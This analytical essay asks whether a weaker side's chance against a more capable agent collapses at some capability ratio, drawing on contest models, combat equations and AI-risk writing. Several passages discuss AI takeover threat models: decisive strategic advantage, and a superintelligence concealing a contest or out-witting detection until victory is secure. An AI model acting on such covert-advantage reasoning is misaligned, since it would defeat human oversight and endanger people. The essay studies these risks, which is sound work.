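# Capability ratios at which resisting a more capable agent becomes futile

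## What it would mean for resistance to become futile

The weaker party to a conflict usually has some chance of winning, and that chance shrinks as the gap in ability grows. It may shrink gradually, or it may change little until the stronger side's lead passes some ratio and then collapse, so that resisting achieves nothing. This is an old question in the study of war, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up because they expect, or fear, machines far more capable than the people who would have to oppose them.

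Chess ratings can be used to estimate how often a weaker player would beat a stronger one. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports a rating of about 1100, typical of a casual amateur. Stockfish 14, a chess program much stronger than any human, has an estimated rating of 3549. The usual formula gives the amateur about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish. At ten games a day, the amateur would win about once every 360 years.

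The ratings come from a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the weaker player is d points behind, the formula (which Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, write out in full) gives an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, so E is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing.

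| Points behind | Weaker player's expected score | Odds against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | even |
| 400 | 9.1% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 1% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2,449 (the amateur against Stockfish) | 0.00008% | about 1.3 million to 1 |

Every further 400 points makes the odds ten times worse, with no sudden drop anywhere in the table. The amateur's position is hopeless by any ordinary standard, but it didn't become hopeless at any particular rating.

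The bottom row is somewhat uncertain, because Elo assumed the shape of the curve and fitted the ratings to it, and players 2,400 points apart hardly ever meet. titotal calls the estimates "somewhat crude" for very large differences and guesses that the true chance is lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. Ordinary tournament results point slightly the other way, because weaker players have scored better than Elo's original model predicted.

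### Capability, resources and power

In everyday use, "strength" can refer to both capability and resources. Capability here means skill at reaching goals against opposition, with resources held fixed. Resources are whatever a party can commit to the contest, such as people, weapons, money, computing power, time, or pieces on a board. Power is the combination of capability and resources. Both chess players start with the same pieces, so a rating measures capability alone, and forecasts based on ratings fail when the resources change. The same amateur won most games against Stockfish when the program had to start without its queen.

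Outside games, the two sides rarely start with equal resources, and the difference can outweigh a very large lead in capability. In 2014 an online reading group discussed how much a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to raise its productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and the suggested figure was 10,000-fold. In the comments under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would leave the project with a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Productivity is only a stand-in for capability, but on these figures a party could get a thousand times more out of each dollar than its opponents do and still be less powerful.

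Resources also give an agent little advantage if it will not use them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. In the open-ended games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had nuclear superiority (57% against 43%) but won none, because its opponents predicted that it would not use its weapons. The pattern reversed in games with a deadline.

### Three senses of "futile"

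People call resistance futile for different reasons, and the reasons do not always apply together.

Resistance may be hopeless, as in the amateur's case, meaning that its chance of success is negligible. How small a chance must be to count as negligible depends on what is at stake. A 1% chance that would be negligible to someone betting a week's wages is substantial to someone whose life depends on it.

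Resistance may also lose the weaker side more than it can expect to gain. Write p for the chance of success, V for what success would be worth compared with giving in, and C for the losses from fighting. Resisting is worthwhile only if p × V is greater than C, or p is greater than C/V. If C is a tenth of V, resistance on the Elo curve stops being worthwhile at about 380 points behind. If C is a thousandth of V, it remains worthwhile until about 1,200 points behind. A party that reasons this way switches from fighting to committing nothing once it passes the threshold, so its behaviour can change abruptly even though its chances decline smoothly.

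Finally, resistance may come too late, because the stronger side has won before the weaker side knows that there is a contest. A reader who replied to titotal thought this the most likely way for people to lose to a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, because it would hide the fight from them until it had made sure of victory. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, distinguishes between public and covert capabilities. Nuclear weapons are public, since they work even though everybody knows about them, and often the threat is enough. A covert capability, such as a secret swarm of drones, is useful only until rivals learn of it and can neutralise it.

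A small covert advantage can be decisive, so resistance could come too late even at a capability ratio where the weaker side could still have won an open fight. The outcome depends on how well one side hides and how well the other detects it. titotal supposes that people might discover a rogue AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers and faces the world's armies. A reader replied that detecting deceit is itself a contest of wits, in which the AI would be ahead. Neither offers evidence on how early people would discover the AI.

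### A slope or a step

Here, a threshold is a capability ratio around which the weaker side's chance falls steeply. The threshold is sharp, and the curve has a step, if the chance is substantial on one side of the ratio and almost zero on the other. If the chance falls more gradually than that, the curve has a slope.

In one hypothetical conflict, the weaker side wins three times in ten as long as its opponent is less than four times as capable, and never wins beyond that. In another, its odds get ten times worse with every tenfold increase in the capability ratio. Someone who wanted to keep resistance possible in the first conflict would hold the ratio below four, with some margin for error. The second has no such threshold, so a limit at odds of 100 to 1 against the weaker side would be no more natural than one at 50 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

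The shape of the curve matters for proposals to put a safety limit on how capable AI systems may become. If risk rises smoothly with capability, regulators can still set a limit, just as governments set speed limits though the risk of a fatal crash rises smoothly with speed. But they then have to decide how much risk to accept, and the people bound by the limit can always argue for a slightly higher one.

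### What the weaker side is trying to achieve

In chess the weaker player can hope for a win or a draw. In other conflicts "prevailing" may mean defeating the stronger side, surviving it, or making it stop, and some of these are harder than others. A small country with no prospect of conquering a large one may still have a fair chance of inflicting enough losses to make the large one abandon an invasion.

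Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which criticizes the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence, examines the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. The new technology would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) separates two tiers of advantage. AI-enabled cyberweapons or drones might give one state sweeping superiority while leaving its rival's nuclear deterrent intact. Only a "strategic monopoly" would end deterrence as well. In the range between the two tiers, the weaker state cannot win but can still make the stronger one stop.

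The width of that range depends on what deterrence requires. According to pimpale, it requires leaders who are able and willing to strike back, weapons that survive a first strike, and damage that the attacker cares about. The stronger side has to remove only one of these. It might kill the leadership, destroy every missile and submarine, or build shelters and missile defences, and there is no reason to expect all of these to become possible at the same ratio.

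Survival is a separate aim, since a weaker party can lose all say over its future and still live. Chimpanzees still exist, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that humans have disempowered them, and that this did not require any single human or institution to rule the world. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, notes that dominating the world may be a much higher bar than threatening to destroy it, so a party might be able to wipe out its rivals well before it could rule them. Resistance can therefore become futile at a different capability ratio for each aim, and for some aims it may never become futile.

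### Why a ratio needs a true zero

Saying that one party is four times as capable as another is meaningful only if capability is measured on a scale where zero means none. Counts of soldiers, dollars or kilograms meet this condition, but temperatures in Celsius do not, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

Elo ratings fail in the same way. Stockfish's 3549 is about 3.2 times the amateur's 1100, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the quotient to 2.2 without changing any predicted result. IQ has no score that represents an absence of intelligence, and ten points may mean different things at different places on the scale. Indices that combine an AI system's results on several benchmarks (standardised tests) have a zero and a unit chosen by their makers. Even with the percentage of correct answers, replacing easy questions with hard ones changes the ratio between two systems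 without changing either system. On scales like these, one can describe a capability gap but not a capability ratio.

Elo ratings can be converted into a true ratio using the older Bradley-Terry model that underlies them. The model gives each player a positive number for strength and sets a player's expected score equal to that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Economists call a rule of this general kind a contest success function. As Neumann and Gros explain, an Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength, so a gap of 400 points is a strength ratio of 10, and Stockfish is about 1.3 million times as strong as the amateur. But this ratio only restates the odds of winning, so it cannot be used to predict where resistance becomes hopeless.

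A useful capability ratio has to be based on something measured separately from the contest. Neumann and Gros did this for two board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They trained many copies of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, with different amounts of computation, and found that strength grew as the 0.55th power of the computation used in training. A player trained with ten times its opponent's computation is therefore about 3.5 times as strong, and the opponent's expected score is 22%. The relation held until the programs approached perfect play, where further improvement is impossible. Computation has a true zero, so ratios of it are meaningful, but it is an input to capability rather than capability itself. The exponent may also differ between games, and results for Hex, another board game, imply one of about 1.3.

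Nobody has a comparable scale for capability in the world at large. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes this complaint against *Superintelligence* (2014), the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that shaped much of the debate. In Benthall's summary, Bostrom's argument begins from the claim that a system with enough intelligence relative to other systems will determine the fate of the world. This claim compares quantities of intelligence, but Bostrom gives no units and never defines intelligence in a way that would let anyone quantify it. Benthall accepts the claim for the sake of argument and spends the paper on doubts that an AI could improve itself explosively. But the missing units are a serious problem for a threshold ratio.

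### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the position in which resistance has become futile a decisive strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) quotes the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient" for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the EA Forum entry, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* expects future societies to be better than those of 2021 at detecting and containing dangerous AI, partly with the help of other AI. The advantage needed can also differ between fields. In biological warfare, to use Sotala's example, the level of offensive skill that poses a major risk depends on the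 world's defences. An AI would need to be superhuman only at whatever turned out to be crucial, so there may be several ratios to watch.

The word "sufficient" makes the concept all-or-nothing. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Taken literally, that leaves the weaker side no chance at all. But defining the concept with a threshold is not evidence that real conflicts have one. pimpale proposes a looser test that is easier to apply, which is whether a party has the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Bostrom left willingness out of the definition, but GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended nuclear games are a reason to include it.

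An agent can cause serious harm well before it can achieve domination. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a risk of a global catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. A society could face that risk and still be able to defeat the agent.

No one knows how capable an AI would have to be to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this among its open research questions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that development may be continuous, in the sense that no single step up in capability delivers the advantage. How fast the capability ratio between two parties grows is a separate question from whether the weaker party's chances fall gradually or sharply as the ratio rises. Capability could grow gradually and still carry one side over a sharp threshold, and a sudden jump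 in capability could make a gradual decline in the weaker party's chances look like a threshold.

Nobody has watched people contend with an opponent that outclasses them at everything, so the evidence has to come from mathematical models of contests, models and arguments about AI, the record of wars and conquests, games against superhuman programs, and contests involving language models.

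## How contest models turn a ratio into a chance of winning

The best-known contest success function (a formula for each side's chance of winning) comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, the money and effort that firms and interest groups spend to win favours from government. Other economists have applied it to lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns, sport and war. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares it with a rival formula. The chance of winning depends on the ratio between the sides in Tullock's formula but not in the rival one.

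### The ratio form

In Tullock's formula the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' inputs. If the stronger side puts in R times as much as the weaker, the weaker side's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + R^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, which sets how strongly an advantage affects the chance of winning. Hirshleifer assumes that both sides' resources are equally effective, but notes that one could multiply each side's input by an effectiveness coefficient. This coefficient is a natural way to represent capability. R is then a ratio of power, which equals the capability ratio when both sides have equal resources.

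| Stronger side's advantage (R) | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 33.3% | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Against an opponent ten times as powerful, the weaker side wins about one contest in eleven if m is 1 and one in a thousand if m is 3. But no column has a sudden drop. Every doubling of R divides the weaker side's odds by 2^m, whether R rises from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. In percentage points, the losses shrink as the advantage grows. With m at 2, going from equality to 2 to 1 lowers the weaker side's chance of winning by 30 points, the next doubling lowers it by 14, and the one after that by 4.

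How much a side gains by adding to its own forces depends on m and on how large those forces already are. If m is 1 or less, the first soldiers add the most to its chance of winning and each later one adds less. If m is larger, each added soldier is worth more than the last until the side's chance reaches (m − 1)/2m, where Hirshleifer calculates that the curve is steepest. For m = 2, that is a 25% chance, reached with 58% of the opponent's forces. For m = 3, it is a one in three chance, reached with 79%. The steepest point always comes before the two sides are equal. Hirshleifer thinks this is wrong for war, where he sees an enormous gain in going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more.

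### The difference form

Hirshleifer's alternative depends on how much more the stronger side has committed, in absolute terms. If the stronger side commits D more units than the weaker, the weaker side's chance is

1 / (1 + e^(kD))

where e is about 2.718 and k is a constant that plays the part of m. The curve is logistic (S-shaped) and is steepest where the sides are equal, as Hirshleifer wanted.

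The two forms also give different results for a side that commits nothing. In the ratio form, that side loses everything if its opponent commits anything. In the difference form, against an opponent who commits 100 units, it still keeps 12% if k is 0.02 and 2% if k is 0.04. These percentages can mean a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Hirshleifer defends them mainly as shares, because even an unopposed victor must use resources to locate and extract all the spoils. A side that can keep something without fighting may choose to submit.

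For a threshold ratio, what matters most is what happens when both sides double their forces.

| Forces | Weaker side's chance, ratio form (m = 1) | Weaker side's chance, difference form (k = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 against 100 | 33% | 27% |
| 100 against 200 | 33% | 12% |
| 200 against 400 | 33% | 2% |

The ratio is 2 to 1 in every row. If the difference form is right, the weaker side can have a fair chance or almost none at that ratio, depending on the size of the forces, so no ratio could be critical. Adding the same number of units to both sides changes the weaker side's chance only in the ratio form. If each side in the top row receives 1,000 more units, that chance rises to 49% in the ratio form but stays at 27% in the difference form.

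Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, when the battlefield is uniform, both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. He expects the difference form where there are sanctuaries and refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. He didn't test either expectation, and doing so is hard. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, point out that the Second World War entries in the main set of battle data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so nobody can fit the difference form to them.

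Some models fall between the two standard forms. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) adds a fixed head start to what each side's effort earns. In one example, three contestants make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a head start of 1. Their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so even the contestant who makes no effort has some chance. If everyone doubles their effort, that contestant's chance falls to 1/9, because the head start is now smaller relative to total effort. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) presents a general class of models that includes both standard forms. Real conflicts could lie anywhere between the two, with the ratio mattering a good deal but not settling the outcome alone.

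### A step appears only in the limit

Decisiveness can be much higher than 3. When m is 10, the weaker side wins 28% of the time against an opponent with a 10% advantage, and about 2% of the time against one with a 50% advantage. When m is 100, a 10% advantage leaves the weaker side less than one chance in 10,000. As m goes to infinity, the curve becomes a step and the weaker side never wins. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's equations of combat are this limiting case, since the larger force (after adjusting for effectiveness) is certain to win.

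But the step is at equality, so any disadvantage is fatal, however small. This differs from the claim that a side can resist up to four or ten to one and no further. Putting the step at four to one takes a further assumption, for example that defenders' positions are good enough to make each defender worth four attackers. Jia and Skaperdas note that defenders typically, though not always, have an advantage. Even with that assumption, the step comes where the two sides have equal power, counting the value of the position.

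For any finite m, the chance of winning rises continuously with the capability ratio, although a high m can make the rise near equality steep enough to count as a threshold for practical purposes. The size of m in real conflicts therefore matters, but it cannot be inferred from results alone.

### Elo ratings and the problem of scale

The Elo formula is the ratio form in another notation. Seven (2026) notes in *Aggregating Elo Ratings* that the Bradley-Terry strengths behind the ratings combine in the same way as the inputs in Tullock's formula when m equals 1.

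Setting m to 1 is only a convention, because game results, however many, determine the odds, R^m, but not R or m separately. Odds of 100 to 1, which correspond to 800 Elo points, fit a capability ratio of 100 with m = 1, a ratio of 10 with m = 2, or a ratio of 4.6 with m = 3. Similarly, if the odds against an amateur playing Stockfish are 1.3 million to 1, the program may be 1.3 million times as capable as the amateur, or about ten times as capable at a game whose decisiveness, m, is about six.

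This is a problem for anyone who claims to have found a critical ratio. Suppose a researcher measures capability on some scale and finds that the weaker side's chance of winning falls below 1% at a ratio of about 10. If a colleague uses the square of that scale, the critical ratio becomes about 100, and with the square root it becomes about 3.2. Both new scales still have a true zero and put everyone in the same order. They also predict the same results, because the decisiveness changes to compensate, from 2 to 1 for the square and from 2 to 4 for the square root.

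Current ratings of AI systems have the same limitation. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates AI models by contests between the artifacts they build, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates language models, both use the Elo scale. The difference between two Elo ratings gives the odds of winning, but converting it into a capability ratio requires a value for m.

Measuring an input separately solves this, but the result applies only to that input and that contest. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago, which is the decisiveness of training computation in those games. If the relation held that far, a player would need about 4,300 times its opponent's computation to reach odds of 100 to 1. In Hex, where the exponent is about 1.3, it would need only about 35 times as much.

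The choice between the two standard forms, ratio and difference, is partly a choice of scale. The same formula is the difference form when its inputs are Elo ratings and the ratio form when they are strengths. Hirshleifer's question about which form suits which kind of conflict therefore has an answer only after someone chooses a definite unit for the inputs, such as soldiers or dollars.

A single number may also fail to describe capability. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a test on about 200 chess programs in which the Bradley-Terry model behind Elo fitted the results poorly. Seven gives an example of three players rated differently at classical, rapid and blitz chess. The first is rated 2800, 2400 and 2000 in those formats, the second 2400, 2000 and 2800, and the third 2000, 2800 and 2400. If the format is chosen at random, each player beats one of the others about 61% of the time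 and loses to the other equally often. No ratio of overall capability can represent this, because any such ratio would have to rank the players. The same problem could arise in conflicts where the form of fighting is uncertain.

### What fixes the decisiveness

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) collects the ways economists have derived these formulas from simpler assumptions. The derivations give m a meaning and show what conditions would give a contest a critical ratio.

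The most useful derivation for this purpose assumes that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, luck, and that the better performance wins. *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions* (Jia, 2008) shows that this gives the ratio form when luck follows an inverse exponential distribution. The higher the exponent m, the less luck varies. With m at 1, a performance at the upper quartile (better than three quarters of a side's performances) is nearly five times as good as one at the lower quartile. With m at 3 it is 1.7 times as good, and with m at 10 only 1.2 times. When luck varies this little, a side with a 50% disadvantage can hardly ever make it up. If luck didn't vary at all, the chance of winning would be a step function, with the side that puts in more effort always winning.

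In some contests the noise comes from searching. Jia and colleagues describe a tournament in which firms pay for experiments and the firm with the best idea wins everything. Each experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs one experiment against a rival's ten wins one time in eleven. This is the ratio form with m equal to 1. m would equal 2 only if ten times the spending bought a hundred times as many experiments.

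A side that only needs a draw is more likely to succeed. Jia and Skaperdas describe an extension in which neither side wins unless it outperforms the other by some margin. If that margin is a factor of two, m is 1 and the stronger side has a tenfold advantage, the weaker side wins about 5% of the time but avoids defeat about 17% of the time. The curve for avoiding defeat is higher than the curve for winning, and just as smooth.

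The shape of the noise matters most when the sides are far apart. Elo originally assumed that performances follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, but the formula now in use corresponds to the extreme value distribution, as *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) explains. If both versions give the weaker player 1 chance in 11 at 400 points behind, then at 800 points the current formula gives 1 in 101 and the normal distribution gives about 1 in 260. At 1,200 points, the chances are 1 in 1,001 and about 1 in 32,000, respectively.

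With normal noise, the weaker side's odds worsen faster and faster as the gap grows, but they never drop suddenly. Jia and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that distinguishing the models statistically would take an unrealistic amount of data. This must be hardest at large gaps, because upsets there are so rare.

Both of these distributions allow unlimited luck. If luck has a limit, the weaker side's chance can reach exactly zero. Suppose luck can multiply a side's performance by anything from one half to two, with every value equally likely. A side facing an opponent at least four times as powerful can then never win, because its best performance is no better than the opponent's worst. Four to one is therefore a true critical ratio, but the weaker side's chance has already fallen to 11% at 2 to 1 and 2% at 3 to 1, so the final drop to zero makes little practical difference.

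Another derivation starts from axioms, which are general properties that a contest ought to have. The ratio form follows if the contest between any two parties does not depend on what third parties do, and if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number does not change anyone's chances. The difference form follows if the second axiom is replaced by one saying that adding the same amount to everyone's effort does not change anyone's chances. Neither set of axioms determines m, since every positive value satisfies them.

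Yu also notes that these proofs work only for three or more contestants. With two, the condition about third parties is always met, and a curve that drops sharply at four to one still satisfies the condition about multiplying efforts. So the axioms do not rule out a critical ratio in a conflict between two sides.

Some contests, though not wars, have a designer who chooses the decisiveness, m. Jia and colleagues discuss governments that design lobbying contests to suit their own aims, and in some of these cases the best m is between 1 and 2.

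Persuasion can also decide a contest, as in a lawsuit. In Jia and colleagues' model, the plaintiff and the defendant each produce evidence for a judge who has a prior belief about the defendant's guilt. The judge updates the odds of guilt by the ratio of the two sides' evidence, raised to a power that reflects the judge's sensitivity to evidence. Psychologists have found similar power laws in how people perceive brightness and loudness. If the judge convicts with a probability equal to the updated belief, each side's chance of winning follows the ratio form, with the judge's sensitivity as the decisiveness.

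Real judges are supposed to apply a standard of proof instead. Suppose a judge starts undecided, weighs the evidence in simple proportion, and convicts only if more than 80% sure of guilt. The defendant then wins whenever the plaintiff's evidence is at most four times as strong as the defendant's, and loses otherwise. This sharp threshold comes entirely from the 80% standard. A 90% standard would put it at nine to one.

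If the parties do not know which way the judge leans at the start, the defendant's chance of winning, as they see it, falls gradually as the plaintiff's evidence gets stronger instead of dropping all at once, even though the judge still applies a fixed rule. If they consider every degree of initial belief equally likely, that chance is 67% when the plaintiff's evidence is twice as strong as the defendant's, 50% when it is four times as strong and 33% when it is eight times as strong.

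The basic functions have no critical ratio unless a modeler adds one, through a standard of proof, a limit on luck or a bonus for defenders. A claim that resistance fails beyond a certain ratio therefore needs evidence that the conflict has one of these features, or that its decisiveness is so high that the chance of winning is almost a step function of the ratio.

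## How long fights, large forces and many fronts make the curve steeper

A mild advantage makes little difference in a single contest decided largely by luck. But wars, election campaigns and break-ins to computer networks consist of many smaller contests, which can combine to make a mild advantage almost decisive. This can happen when rounds repeat until one side has nothing left, when two forces wear each other down, when they fight on many fronts at once, or when a plan works only if every step succeeds.

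### Repeated rounds

In the problem that mathematicians call gambler's ruin, two players start with N coins each. The loser of every round hands one coin to the winner, and they play until one of them has none. If the stronger player wins each round with chance p and the weaker with chance q, the weaker player's chance of winning the match is

q^N / (p^N + q^N)

In any sequence of rounds that ends with the weaker player holding all the coins, the weaker player has won exactly N more rounds than it lost. Swapping the winner and loser of every round gives a sequence that ends with the stronger player holding all the coins, and this new sequence is (p/q)^N times as likely as the original. The swap pairs each sequence the weaker player wins with exactly one the stronger player wins, so the stronger player's odds of winning the match are (p/q)^N to 1.

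This is the ratio form of the contest function. The ratio is the odds of winning a single round, and the decisiveness, m, is the number of coins. In the table, the stronger player wins 55 rounds in 100, equivalent to a lead of about 35 Elo points.

| Coins per player | Weaker player's chance if the winner keeps the coin | Weaker player's chance if the coin leaves the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
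| 10 | 12% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 100 | 1 in 520 million | 8% |

The match is much shorter if lost coins leave the game instead of going to the winner, because it ends as soon as one player has lost N rounds. With 50 coins each, that takes at most 99 rounds, compared with an average of about 500 when the winner keeps the coins, so luck has less time to even out. Captured territory and equipment go to the winner, like the coins in the longer game, but dead soldiers do not.

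Extra resources are a poor substitute for skill in this game. A weaker player with 50 coins against an opponent's five still wins only 37% of matches. Unlimited coins would not help, because it would still have to get five rounds ahead of a better player.

### Attrition

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published equations in 1916 for the losses that two forces inflict on each other. The equations lead to different laws for different kinds of fighting.

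If fighters meet one-on-one, a force's strength is its skill multiplied by its numbers. This is Lanchester's linear law, which *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) associates with combat under "ancient conditions". When 100 fighters meet 50 of equal skill, the larger force wins with 50 survivors.

With guns, everyone can fire at everyone. Let x and y be the numbers on the two sides, and a and b the rates at which each of their fighters puts an enemy out of action. Then

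dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

Under these equations, ax² and by² both fall at the rate 2abxy, so their difference, ax² − by², never changes. The side with the larger quantity therefore still has fighters left when the other has none, a result known as the square law. If 100 fighters meet 50 of equal skill, the difference between the squares stays at 100² − 50² = 7,500. When the smaller force is destroyed, the larger has √7,500, or about 87, fighters left, having lost about 13.

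Under the square law, strength is skill multiplied by the square of numbers. A force with a third of its opponent's numbers needs nine times the skill to match it, compared with three times under the linear law. With a thousandth of the numbers, it would need a million times the skill. Even a very large capability ratio can therefore make up for only a moderate shortage of fighters.

Conditions that slow both sides' losses equally, such as poor visibility, change how long a battle lasts but not who wins or how many survive (Kearney and Martin, 2019, *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*).

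Lanchester's equations leave out chance. Williams and McIlroy (1998) studied a random version in *The OK Corral and the Power of the Law*, named after an 1881 gunfight in Arizona. Two lines of gunmen, all very poor shots, fire at each other until everyone in one line is dead. When m men face n, the side with m makes the next kill with probability m/(m + n).

Kingman (1999), in *Martingales in the OK Corral*, calculated the chance of winning when both lines of gunmen are long. The larger side wins more than 99.97% of the time if its lead exceeds twice the square root of the total number of gunmen. With 10,000 gunmen, that is a lead of 200, or 5,100 against 4,900. With a million, it is 501,000 against 499,000, a numerical advantage of only 0.4%. The rule is less exact for 100 gunmen, where it requires about 60 against 40.

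Kearney and Martin give an approximation that also allows for differences in skill. The table shows the weaker side's chance of winning, calculated with this approximation, when its opponent has either 10% more fighters or equal numbers with 10% more skill.

| Weaker side's fighters | Opponent has 10% more fighters | Opponent has 10% more skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 43% |
| 100 | 12% | 28% |
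| 1,000 | 0.008% | 3% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of capability alone. A capability ratio of 1.1 to 1 hardly matters in a skirmish but is close to decisive in a battle between thousands. The curve still has no sudden jump at any finite size. Its steepness grows with the square root of the number of fighters, whereas in gambler's ruin it grows in proportion to the number of coins.

In small fights, the side favored by the square law can lose through bad luck. Kearney and Martin calculate that 12 fighters beat 10 of equal skill 77% of the time. The square law favors the same 12 against eight fighters with twice their skill (144 to 128), but they win only 57.5% of the time.

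Luck also decides which side wins an even fight, and the square law then makes the victory lopsided, because a side that happens to get ahead inflicts losses faster than it takes them. Williams and McIlroy computed that when 8,192 gunmen face 8,192, an average of about 904 survive, although Lanchester's equations predict that the two sides will wipe each other out. Luck makes almost no difference when 8,704 face 7,680. The random model then leaves 4,093 survivors on average, compared with 4,096 under Lanchester's equations.

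Later studies have used records of battles to test whether numbers really count this heavily. Even simulations give some reason to doubt that they do. *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton* gives a formula for the results of MANA, a computer simulation of combat. According to the formula, superior numbers improve a side's ratio of losses less than the square law predicts.

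### Many fronts

In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders each divide a fixed force among n battlefields without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more to a field wins it. Both have to randomise, because an opponent could exploit any predictable plan.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the game to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. Gross and Wagner solved it for two fields and unequal budgets in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force. In 2006, the economist Brian Roberson solved it for three or more equally valuable fields.

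Roberson and Kvasov (2010) point out in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* that a side with n times its opponent's budget can be certain of winning all n fields. It does this by sending each field as much as the weaker side has in total, assuming that the stronger side wins ties. The critical ratio, at which the weaker side can no longer win any field, therefore equals the number of fields, so with a hundred fields it is a hundred to one.

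Below that ratio, the weaker side can expect to win some fields. If the stronger side has R times the weaker side's budget, and R is less than n/2, Roberson's solution gives the weaker side an average of 1/(2R) of the fields. For R between n/2 and n − 1, the average share is 2/n − 2R/n². *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) restates this formula. With ten fields, the shares are as follows.

| Stronger side's budget, as a multiple of the weaker's | Weaker side's average share of ten fields |
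|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 9 | 2% |
| Just under 10 | 1% |
| 10 or more | 0% |

The last drop, from 1% to nothing, is too small to matter much, but with two fields the last drop is large. Suppose the weaker side has 10 units and the stronger side has 19. The stronger side cannot put 10 units on both fields, so the weaker side can send everything to one field at random and win that field at least half the time. The stronger side can hold the weaker side to exactly half by putting 10 units on one field and 9 on the other, also at random. The same argument gives the weaker side a 50% chance of winning a field whenever the stronger side has at least 15 units but fewer than 20. At 20 units the chance falls to zero, so this is a sharp threshold in the full sense.

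With n fields, the weaker side's chance of winning at least one falls from 1/n to zero at the critical ratio. Adding fields makes this drop smaller and means it happens only at a larger disadvantage, so more fronts can help the weaker side. On a single field where the larger force always wins, even a slightly smaller force loses. With ten fields, a side with a fifth of its opponent's budget still wins one on average, which may be enough if it only needs a foothold.

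The critical ratio also depends on the rule that decides who wins each battlefield. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, compare the "auction" rule, under which the larger force always wins, with a "lottery" rule, which is the ratio form with m equal to 1. Under the lottery rule, the weaker side keeps some chance of winning, however large the stronger side's advantage.

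### Chains of steps

Some plans succeed only if every step succeeds. If the steps are independent, the plan's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. One simulated network attack used to test language models has 32 steps, and the figures below are for a plan of that length.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all 32 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
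| 99% | 72% |

An attacker that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes the whole 32-step chain about 15 times as often as one that succeeds 90% of the time, though someone who tested them only on single steps might see little difference. Raising the chance of completing all 32 steps from 10% to 90% requires raising the success rate at each step from 93.1% to 99.7%.

Whether this counts as a threshold depends on how one measures capability. If an attacker's odds of success at each step are proportional to its capability (the ratio form with m equal to 1), raising its chance of success at a single step from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in capability. The same rise in the chance of completing the 32-step chain takes a 23-fold increase, and a much longer chain would still need about a 22-fold increase. The curve for a chain is therefore somewhat steeper, but adding steps does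 not make it a sharp threshold. Adding steps mainly shifts the curve toward higher capability. With 32 steps, the attacker needs odds of about 46 to 1 at each step for an even chance overall.

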